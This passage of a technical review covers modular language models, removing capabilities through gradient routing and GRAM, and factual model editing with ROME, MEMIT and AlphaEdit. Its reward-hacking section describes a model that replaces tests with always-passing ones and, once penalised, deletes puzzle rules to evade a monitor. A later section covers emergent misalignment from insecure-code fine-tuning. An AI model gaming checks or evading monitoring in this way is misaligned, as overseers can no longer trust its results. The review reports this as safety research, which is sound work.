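Cost is the other argument for BAR. Suppose that training on one subject costs c, and that a developer adds subjects one at a time. Retraining has to process all the old subjects again on each occasion, so the kth addition costs kc and the total for n subjects is

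c + 2c + … + nc = cn(n + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of n. BAR trains only the new expert each time, for a total of nc. With ten subjects that is 55c against 10c. The comparison assumes that the subjects arrive separately, because a developer who had all ten datasets at the beginning could train on them once for about 10c. BAR also makes each unit of training somewhat dearer, since every expert trains next to a frozen partner, and the finished model grows with each subject. Running only two of the five experts for each token would save computation, but it cut the mathematics score from 56.2 to 23.4.

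### EMO: letting the subjects emerge

FlexOlmo and BAR require someone to decide in advance what the subjects are. EMO uses only the boundaries between documents, assuming that the tokens in a document usually concern the same subject. For each training document, it averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens and keeps the experts with the highest averages as a pool. The router must then choose each token's experts from that document's pool. The pool size varies randomly between documents so that the model does not come to depend on one size. EMO also balances the use of experts over a large batch of documents, which avoids spreading a single document across all the experts.

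Wang and colleagues trained EMO, a model with 14 billion weights and 128 experts per layer, eight of which process each token. They also trained a standard model of the same design for comparison. EMO's groups of tokens corresponded to subjects such as health, news reporting and US politics. To test whether part of the model could work alone, they used a few example questions from a subject to find the experts used for that subject, then discarded the rest.

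| Experts kept | Loss of accuracy, EMO | Loss of accuracy, standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of 128 | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 16 of 128 | about 3 points | about 15 points |

With all its experts, EMO scored slightly below the standard model on four of five groups of tests and slightly above it on the other. The largest gap was about two points, on school mathematics.

These results show that a subset of the experts is enough to handle a subject, but not that the discarded experts were unable to handle it. Wang and colleagues suggest that an application for children could leave out experts associated with gambling or adult content. That would require testing whether the model loses the ability when those experts are removed. Methods that mask gradients to confine a capability to one removable module are designed to pass this test.

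They also made a first attempt at a separate upgrade by fine-tuning a subset of 32 experts alone, then putting it back into the full model in place of the originals. The full model improved, but it did not perform as well as the fine-tuned subset running by itself.

### Whether these parts have interfaces

A programmer can replace a part with any other that follows the same interface. An expert formally has an interface: it takes a list of, say, 4,096 numbers and returns another list of the same length. But no specification defines what the numbers mean. Their meaning depends on the attention layers and the other experts, so an expert trained with different shared layers could produce nonsense even though its inputs and outputs have the right length. When Morrison and colleagues averaged whole models that had each trained heavily on a different subject, the result scored 6.5, compared with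 31.3 for the model they had started from.

FlexOlmo comes closest to a real interface because its shared layers never change. Contributors can build experts against the frozen public model without seeing one another's work, and adding or removing an expert leaves every other expert's weights unchanged. However, BAR's experiments show that a model cannot gain some abilities while the shared layers stay frozen.

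BAR gives up part of that stability. A new code expert that has been through reinforcement learning brings its own version of the attention layers, which changes the average that all the other experts use. The router also needs retraining, and it affects every subject because it decides which experts process each token. The upgrade can therefore be trained separately, but adding it changes parts of the model that all the experts share, so a maintainer would have to test every subject again. The small changes in the table suggest that such tests would usually pass.

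In both designs, the experts still depend on the base model they were built on. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that upgrading the base model currently means retraining every expert. Adapters are also tied to one version of their base model. A developer who replaced the base model as often as the experts would lose most of the cost savings.

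## Can a capability be confined to a part that can be removed?

Deleting FlexOlmo's news expert removed the weights trained on news articles, but the rest of the model could still write news. Other researchers try to train models so that deleting a part also removes the ability. They train on all the data, confine what the model learns from one kind of text to a chosen set of weights, and set those weights to zero afterwards. Ideally, the result is the same as a model trained without that text.

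Data filtering produces that model directly. The developer drops the unwanted documents and trains from scratch on the rest, so filtering is the standard against which the other methods here are compared. It is expensive, because a developer who wants to offer virology to vetted laboratories and withhold it from everyone else has to train two models. It also needs accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for hazardous biology. At the setting that caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and dropping everything it flagged removed over 8% of the training data.

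Unlearning takes much less compute because it fine-tunes an already trained model to do badly on the unwanted subject. One method, RMU, corrupts the model's activations on text about that subject. Another, MaxEnt, pushes the model's predictions on such text towards equal probability for every possible next token. Either method can make a model appear to lack the knowledge while most of it remains in the weights.

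### Gradient Routing

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, attach a mask to each example that controls which weights it may update. The mask acts during backpropagation, the procedure that starts from the error and works back through the layers to calculate the gradients. If a is a unit's activation and m is the mask's value for that unit, the network computes

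m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The sum always equals a, so the prediction doesn't change. With m = 1 the unit learns as usual, and with m = 0 the weights that feed into it learn nothing through it. To remove a subject, Cloud and colleagues use the mask as follows:

1. Add spare units to some layers of an untrained network.
2. Run the whole network on a training example and measure the error.
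3. Work back through the layers. If the example contains unwanted material, block or weaken the gradient at the original units of the chosen layers.
4. Update the weights, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for the rest of the data.
5. Delete the spare units and fine-tune briefly on wanted text to repair the damage.

The first test used a model with 28 million weights, trained on a collection of children's stories. The aim was to remove what the model had learned from the 20% of stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When every story was labelled, filtering resisted retraining best. Gradient routing did about as well as RMU, after a correction for gradient routing's general loss of quality. Its performance on the other stories fell in proportion to the amount of text it had routed.

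In a model with 0.7 billion weights, the researchers routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on a set of biology texts and by 1.94 on general web text, so at first it did more harm to the abilities they wanted to keep. The rest of the model had clearly come to rely on the deleted units. They then fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on web text and retrained it on two of the biology texts. After that, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text, so the model had lost some of its biology knowledge.

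### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues' method, Selective Gradient Masking, trains the retained weights to work without the removable ones. It sorts the training data into three groups and treats each differently:

1. For text labelled as unwanted, run the whole network and calculate every gradient. Set the gradients of the retained weights to zero, so that only the removable weights change.
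2. For text that is confidently labelled as wanted, set the removable weights to zero during the forward pass and update the retained weights.
3. For all other text, train normally and update everything.
4. When training ends, set the removable weights to zero permanently.

The first step also differs from Gradient Routing in that it masks the gradients of weights rather than activations. Suppose a retained unit has an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight w, so that it computes a = ux and passes on wa. Blocking the gradient at the activation a stops u from changing. But w still learns from the unwanted text, because its gradient is the error signal multiplied by a, which doesn't pass through the block. The block also stops the gradient from reaching removable weights in earlier layers through this unit. Selective Gradient Masking avoids both problems by calculating all the gradients first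 and then discarding those for u and w.

Shilov and colleagues tested it by removing biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared the result with models trained on filtered text. The weak filter dropped biology articles, and the strict filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table expresses each model's loss as the share of the unfiltered model's training compute needed to reach that loss.

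| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The filtered models exceed 100% on general knowledge because they used the saved compute to train on more general text. On general knowledge, masking wasted about 5% of the training compute. The original Gradient Routing wasted far more, finishing at roughly the level the weak filter had reached after 20% of its training.

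The middle column is harder to judge. Masking removed more biology than the weak filter did, but it also lost 38% on related subjects, compared with 7% for the weak filter. Some of that 38% may be biology in medical articles, which the weak filter left in, and some may be damage to the model's knowledge of medicine itself. The loss doesn't show how much is due to each.

Even with the removable weights in place, the model reached only 15% on biology, so vetted users would have gained little from the complete version. A looser variant, which let biology text update the embeddings and some shared output weights, reached 70% before deletion and 12% after.

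### GRAM: one module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, wanted one model that could serve both kinds of user. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), gives every feed-forward layer a small extra network, or module, for each sensitive subject. The layer adds the outputs of any switched-on modules to the core network's output. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no router that learns to choose between modules.

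When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology module both help to predict it. The virology module always learns from this text, but the core learns from only a fraction of it, which was half in the main experiment. On general text the core always learns, and in a fifth of cases a random module is switched on and learns too. This trains the core to work with or without the modules.

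Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio, which is much like the percentages above. A ratio of 1 means as good as an ordinary model trained on all the data, and 0.5 means as good as that model was halfway through training. They started with a model of 26 million weights and children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own module. The filtering row is an average over five separately trained models. For the adapter row, they trained a base model on general stories only, then added a LoRA adapter for each of the four topics.

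| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights, 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, represented by programs in Lisp, an uncommon programming language. GRAM again came close to the results of filtering, both on general text and on the subjects it kept or removed. Switching on the virology module brought virology to 0.98 without affecting general text.

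GRAM used the same training compute as one ordinary model, a fifth of what the five filtered models needed. The four modules add 40% to the stored feed-forward weights, but each adds only 10% to the computation in those layers when it is on. They can be switched on in any combination, giving 16 configurations. With all four on, performance on virology was as good as with the virology module alone, whereas switching on several LoRA adapters together worsened performance on every subject. In other respects, the adapters did about as well as GRAM in this experiment, and they are simpler to add to an existing training process.

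Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, using proportionally more data for larger models. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. However, they trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion weights. GRAM's score on the subject it kept was unexpectedly high at 5 billion, which they attribute to a change in how they accumulated gradients at that size. The ratio is relative to an ordinary model of the same size, and they note that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

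Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company, which collaborated on the research, has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and may never do so. Nobody has yet shown that the separation survives the later training that turns such a model into an assistant.

### Missing labels

If a filter misses a document, that document trains the whole model. Gradient routing can handle such documents better because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on labelled examples first builds useful units in the removable part of the model. Those units then help to predict similar unlabelled text, which reduces the error and leaves the other weights with less to learn. For example, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one dimension of a model's activations, and the tokens for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento became associated with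 that dimension too.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much of a capability leaks outside the removable part of a model. They trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, leaving 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part meant to hold Spanish, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish, so the leakage was 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model still trains on all the unlabelled Spanish. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models, though the largest was tiny by current standards. Two languages are also easier to tell apart than two branches of biology. When all the Spanish was labelled, filtering removed it just as well and left the model better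 at English.

Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels in their four-subject data and trained on the unlabelled half with every module switched on. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. GRAM scored slightly lower on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99 for filtering. They needed much smaller modules to get good results. They have not yet tested labels that are missing systematically, and real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text.

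Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested systematic gaps of this kind on a model that could cheat for reward, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return both a solution and the code that tests it, so it could earn full reward by replacing the test with one that always passes. It could also delete the rule that each number may be used only once, or substitute an easier puzzle. An automatic monitor detected only the replaced tests. When the researchers penalised the answers the monitor flagged, the model learned to delete the rule instead, and did so in about 26% of its answers.

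GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged and adds two adapters, one of which is deleted after training. Flagged answers update only the adapter that will be deleted, and all other answers update both. During the same training, the adapter that will be kept is also trained alone on programming problems that offer no way to cheat. Before the deletion, the model cheated in up to 38% of answers. Afterwards it hardly ever cheated, and the share of puzzles it solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When both adapters were trained on every answer and the same one was deleted, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

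This isn't evidence that the deleted adapter would catch kinds of cheating that the monitor can't detect, because none of them became common during training. The model kept earning full reward by replacing the test, so it had no incentive to try anything else. Experiments on six simpler tasks, using a model with 135 million weights, are more informative. In these, flagging some forms of cheating also suppressed the unflagged forms, although Ward and colleagues also penalised flagged cheating when they trained the retained adapter alone.

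### Whether removal survives further training

Fine-tuning on a removed subject is a good test of whether the knowledge was missing or only suppressed. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model that had unlearned biology through RMU matched the unfiltered model again after 13 million tokens of biology. The models trained with Selective Gradient Masking and with the strict filter each needed 92 million, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. The masked model was slow to relearn partly because it was slightly worse in general. Compared with a weakly filtered model of equal general quality, it relearned biology faster at first and took about as long overall, so some of the removal was shallow.

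On the children's stories, GRAM's removal was about as durable as filtering, while MaxEnt's was almost completely reversed, as the last column of the table shows. The result was similar with the four sensitive subjects. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on about 0.5 million tokens for each of these subjects, and they expect that fine-tuning on far more would partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model. They used the same amount at every model size, but it was 1.3% of the original material on a subject for the model with 800 million weights and only about 0.2% for the one with 5 billion. This helps explain why removal seemed more durable in larger models.

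### Leakage and inference

Features share directions in ordinary networks, so some knowledge of a removed subject could leak into the shared weights despite the masks. A model might also reconstruct the missing knowledge from related material it was meant to keep. Comparison with a filtered model, which never trained on the removed text, can separate these two problems, because whatever the filtered model can still predict about the subject must come from the rest of the training data.

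On the removed story topics, filtering scored 0.78 and GRAM 0.77, so nearly all of what GRAM could still predict came from general stories. Leakage does occur when the training rule permits it. Roland and colleagues varied how often text on the four topics updated the core:

| Core learns from the four topics | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning on them |
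|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Developers can therefore reduce leakage, but they pay for it in performance on everything they want to keep.

Inference is different, because a model that matches a filtered model must infer as much as the filtered model does. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) examined inference one fact at a time. Its model has a billion weights and trained on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 500 shared units and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article activates its own fixed, pseudo-random set of 100 units from that pool. No mask blocks the gradients, but other articles rarely disturb an article's own units, so those units learn the facts specific to that article first and leave little error for the shared units to correct.

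Ghosal and colleagues then switched off the units for particular articles and compared the results with a model retrained without those articles. Facts that the retrained model couldn't predict mostly disappeared. The retrained model could still predict some facts that had appeared in only one article, apparently from general knowledge or a similar article. Switching off the units didn't remove those facts either. Two methods of unlearning after training did worse, damaging facts in similar articles about as fast as facts in the target articles.

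The tests switched articles off without deleting any weights. Each unit in the pool is shared by about 75,000 articles, so permanently zeroing one article's set would also remove a small part of many other articles' sets.

For dangerous subjects, the more serious problem may be that a model can infer the removed knowledge from what it still knows. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon. They suggest that routing could in principle isolate a narrower ability than filtering can, but none of these experiments demonstrates that. Anthropic accepts that some knowledge may be too entangled for any method to separate cleanly. A reader of Roland and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can work out missing knowledge. The reply was that filtering has the same weakness,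 and that a company running its own model could at least watch for users who supply the missing material in their prompts.

It is also hard to verify that a capability has been removed. GRAM's results measure next-token prediction, which may not show whether a model can still carry out a dangerous task. Directly checking that deletion worked as well as filtering requires a filtered model of the same size, and training one is the extra run that the method was supposed to avoid.

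## Can one fact or habit be changed without disturbing the rest?

Gradient routing has to be in place before training begins. Someone who wants to change one fact or habit in a finished model can either calculate a change to a few weights directly or fine-tune the model on a small set of examples. Researchers call the first approach model editing and have tested it mostly on facts. Fine-tuning is the more common way to change habits, such as how a model writes code or when it refuses a request.

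### How ROME writes a fact into a layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". To find where GPT-2 XL retrieves such facts, they ran it on 1,000 factual statements with and without random noise added to the subject's tokens. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored activations in the noisy runs to their noise-free values, one place at a time. Restoring a middle layer's activations at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

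A feed-forward layer has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a non-linear function, turns a token's activations into a list of numbers k. The second, W, turns k into the layer's output, v = Wk. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats W as a memory in which k is the key and v is the value stored under it. The key for "Space Needle" retrieves a vector that encodes facts about the Space Needle, and later layers extract the city it is in from that vector.

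To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes a key k\* and a new value v\*. It gets k\* by averaging the subject's key over 50 short random prefixes, so that the edit doesn't depend on one context. It finds v\* by gradient descent on the vector itself, with the weights fixed, until the model predicts "Paris" when v\* replaces the layer's output. A KL penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a".

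The remaining step is to find a matrix Ŵ that maps k\* to v\* and changes the other stored pairs as little as possible. Let the columns of K and V be the existing keys and values, and let C = KKᵀ.

1. Assume that training made W the best least-squares fit to the existing pairs. Then WC = VKᵀ.
2. Minimise the same error under the condition Ŵk\* = v\*. The method of Lagrange multipliers adds one term, giving ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ, where Λ is an unknown vector.
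3. Subtract the first equation from the second to get (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.
4. Substitute this into Ŵk\* = v\* to get Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The weight difference is one column multiplied by one row, so it has rank one. Nobody knows which keys a model has stored, but the formula needs only C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text.

ROME uses C to steer the change away from directions that the layer uses often, which reduces interference but does not eliminate it. In the earlier two-input example, which had no such correction, 88% of the change spilled over onto input B. If the layer had received B often enough to make C = 10BBᵀ + I, where I is the identity matrix, the formula would give a change of about (1.36, −0.59) and the spillover would fall to 22%.

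### How researchers score an edit

Most papers on model editing report reliability (which many call efficacy), generalisation and locality (or specificity). Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, to test edits. On this set, an edit passes on the original prompt (reliability) or a rephrased one (generalisation) if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. Locality is tested with prompts about similar, unedited subjects, for which the old object is still correct. It is the share of these prompts on which the old object remains more probable than the new one.

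All three scores compare only two answers, so a score near 50% may mean that the model is guessing. The other common dataset, zsRE, has a stricter efficacy test, which requires the new answer to be the model's top prediction. Its locality score is based on random unrelated questions. Meng and colleagues found that this score detects damage poorly, as damage is most likely to affect similar subjects.

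The table shows results for single edits to GPT-2 XL on CounterFact. MEND is a hypernetwork that converts the gradient for a new fact into a weight change.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
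| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning lost either generalisation or locality, while ROME largely kept both. After ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote about Curie working with "a fellow physician" and still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. After MEND made the same change, the model placed Millikan in medicine too.

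Even so, ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is" does not change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit. Human judges also found text from models edited with ROME somewhat less fluent than text from models given the limited fine-tuning.

### Editing many facts, and protecting old ones

ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands together. It drops the condition that each new fact must be exact and instead minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs. If K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and R = V₁ − WK₁ is how far the current layer is from returning the new values, then the weight difference is

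Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Here C₀ is the estimate of C multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets the weight of old associations relative to new ones. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J), which keeps the change to each layer small. After 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, MEMIT's efficacy was 96.7% and its generalisation 89.7%. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, efficacy was 21.0% and generalisation 19.6%.

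MEMIT weighs damage to old facts against success on new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to rule the damage out. They collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and find the directions that these keys hardly use. A matrix P projects any weight change onto those directions. If the keys have no component along them, then PK₀ = 0, and

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

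If the weight change Δ acts only on directions that no key in the sample uses, the layer's output for those keys stays exactly the same, however large Δ is. Real keys use every direction at least a little, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused when its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is below 0.01. The guarantee is therefore approximate. Another term in the objective penalizes changes to the layer's output for the keys of earlier edits.

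They compared the methods on LLaMA3 with 8 billion weights after 2,000 CounterFact edits made in succession.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit did far better than the others, but locality still fell by more than 21 points. Its projection protects only the sampled keys, and the test uses subjects chosen for their similarity to the edited one. Those subjects' keys probably overlap with the edited key in directions that the projection does not protect.

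### What an edit should change but doesn't

If a model learns that Lionel Messi has moved to a club in another country, its answer about where Messi lives should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark for such consequences. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. Their six tests ask whether:

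- the new sibling now has Prince as a sibling;
- the model can name the profession of Prince's sibling;
- it can name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince;
- the edit also holds for "Prince Roger Nelson";
- Prince's other siblings are still siblings;
- Prince's mother is still the same person.

The evaluation counted only edits that had succeeded on the basic prompt, and only questions whose original answers the model knew beforehand. Average accuracy was still only 38% to 66%, depending on the model, method and set of facts. Accuracy on questions that used aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting. GPT-2 XL edited with ROME was correct on 26.5% of questions about logical consequences and about 38% of each kind of two-step question.

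The last test in the list measures locality. ROME scored 37.6% on it with the same model, meaning that its edits changed most of the facts about the edited subject that should have stayed the same. CounterFact's locality score doesn't reflect these changes because it covers only facts about other subjects.

In a sample of ROME's failures on LLaMA, the model most often avoided answering (45% of cases). It gave the old answer in 20.5% and something wrong or irrelevant in the rest. Leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that", scored 29 points higher than ROME on LLaMA.

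Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models absorb an implanted fact, including whether it carries over to related contexts. Direct editing methods failed to implant facts deeply. Fine-tuning on many machine-written documents that take the fact for granted often succeeded, though facts that contradict basic knowledge of the world remained brittle. This training is much closer to how the model learned its other facts, but it is no longer a small, calculated change.

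### Damage from successive edits

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied ROME to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J up to 1,000 times in succession, with no subject edited twice. At first almost every new edit succeeded, but the models slowly forgot earlier edits, gave more wrong answers about neighbouring subjects and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit, which they call a "disabling edit", made the model forget nearly all earlier edits and fail at every other task. Later edits also stopped working.

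*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reworked the implementation to prevent the collapse, but later tests showed that long sequences of edits were still impractical with the new version.

AlphaEdit keeps working through more edits. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed its main scores at 2,000 edits and then tested it up to 10,000. The table shows its efficacy on CounterFact.

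| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

The middle column is hard to trust because GPT-J is unlikely to have lost thousands of facts by the 5,000th edit and recovered them after 5,000 more. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation. The damage to other abilities is clearer. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on BoolQ, a reading test, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, the model also became worse at identifying which prompts to refuse.

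The method's success also depends on the architecture. Its efficacy was 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% on Gemma-2-2B. Gemma normalises the output of each feed-forward layer, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this rescaling keeps the calculated change from reaching later layers as the formula assumes. The method also failed on Phi-3, but that model's scores were close to chance before any edit.

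The researchers could not reproduce AlphaEdit's scores for the quality of generated text at all. The edited models wrote incoherently, even after the researchers replaced a faulty text-generation function in the published code. They could not tell whether another bug or the edits themselves caused this. A model can evidently score well on all three standard measures and still produce incoherent text.

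### Tests that give the answer away

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) explains how the usual test can overstate an edit's success. Suppose a model is edited to answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked "To whom was Grete Stern married?" The test checks each token of the answer after giving the model the correct tokens before it. A model that would have begun with another name is still given "Horacio" and can get credit for predicting "Coppola". The test also stops where the correct answer ends, so it ignores whatever the model would have written next.

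The paper builds a new benchmark from 19,249 ordinary quiz and search questions and tries to correct each model's wrong answers. In its realistic test, the model writes its own answer and decides when to stop, and a second language model judges the result. The table gives the figures for Llama-2-7b-chat. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while GRACE and WISE store edits in added components and leave the original weights unchanged.

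| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 successive edits, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 61.1% | 53.1% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| ROME (reworked version) | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% |

Single edits succeed 38.5% of the time on average, against about 96% on the usual test. Much of the gap comes from models that give the intended answer and then keep writing. Asked who was the first woman nominated to the upper house of India's parliament, one edited model gave the intended answer, Mary Kom, and went on to call her the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics. When the researchers prompted Llama-3-8b with only the question and let it decide when to stop, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. Such an edit arguably did install the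 fact, but the reply is wrong or useless to a user, and the unwanted text is itself a side effect.

After 1,000 edits in the realistic test, locality averaged 21.3% across methods and models. GRACE kept a perfect locality score but hardly ever produced the new answers, so an edit can easily score perfectly on locality by doing almost nothing.

### Model editing in 2026

The strongest results since then come partly from giving up special formulas. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that earlier comparisons had fine-tuned the model on one fact until it was learned, then moved to the next and never returned, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Making several passes over the whole set, as ordinary training does, with no other change, raised FT-M's success on 1,000 zsRE edits from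 75.3% to 99.7% on Llama 3 8B and from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral 7B. Updating on several facts at once then reduced the harm to general abilities.

Yang and colleagues' final method, LocFT-BF, trains only one layer, or one matrix within it. It beat the best earlier methods by an average of 33.7% in success rate. It also handled 100,000 edits, and models with up to 72 billion weights, without loss of general abilities. They also tried 160 locations in Llama 3 8B and found that training nearly any of them could teach the model the new facts. A fact can therefore be changed without first finding where the model retrieves it, although the choice of location still affects generalisation and side effects.

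When a new edit arrives, LocFT-BF can add it to the list of all edits so far and fine-tune again, which is more like rebuilding a program from source than patching it. This suggests that an edit could be withdrawn cleanly by deleting it from the list and retraining from the original model.

AlphaEdit requires a layer's output to stay the same on the protected examples. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) point out in *CrispEdit* that this is stricter than necessary, because an output can change without making the model's predictions worse. Their method also protects certain directions, but chooses them by measuring how sharply the loss on a reference dataset rises in each one. It then removes the parts of an update that point in the steepest directions. They prove that, within a single layer, CrispEdit allows every direction that AlphaEdit allows. When they tested edits with the model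 writing its own answers, general abilities fell by less than 1% on average. With the measurements already stored, 3,000 edits took six minutes on one graphics card.

Work also continues on both older approaches. *LOKI* (2026) extends projection to long sequences of edits without extra parameters or an external memory. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) instead retrieves the relevant edits when a question arrives, which is closer to the prompting method that did best in Cohen and colleagues' tests.

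### Emergent misalignment

Fact editors are designed to limit what else changes. Ordinary fine-tuning on a narrow task has no such limit unless someone adds one, and its side effects can go well beyond forgetting. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on conversations in which the assistant's replies contained code with security vulnerabilities. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises and extends this work. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful replies to general prompts unrelated to programming. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

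Two control experiments narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to produce the effect. Models trained on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational did not become misaligned either, so the vulnerable code can't be the cause by itself. The two kinds of insecure-code training differ in the assistant's apparent purpose. In one, the assistant teaches someone about vulnerabilities, while in the other it gives the user vulnerable code without a good reason.

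One explanation is that training strengthens a general tendency to harm the user, because that tendency makes the insecure replies more likely. Under Ren and colleagues' approximation, this could happen if harmful replies on different subjects have similar gradients. The full title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the process as an erosion of safety alignment. The secure-code control is evidence against a simple version of that idea, in which any fine-tuning on code erodes safety training.

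The educational control also suggests that developers could prevent the problem by stating a legitimate purpose in the training prompts when the data contains behaviour that would otherwise look malicious. Another candidate is GRAFT, Ward and colleagues' method with a deletable adapter, although they developed it for models that cheat on their tasks. Tests of the fine-tuned task can't show whether any such method worked. A programming benchmark, for example, would have detected the insecure code but not changes in behaviour outside programming.

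### Subliminal learning

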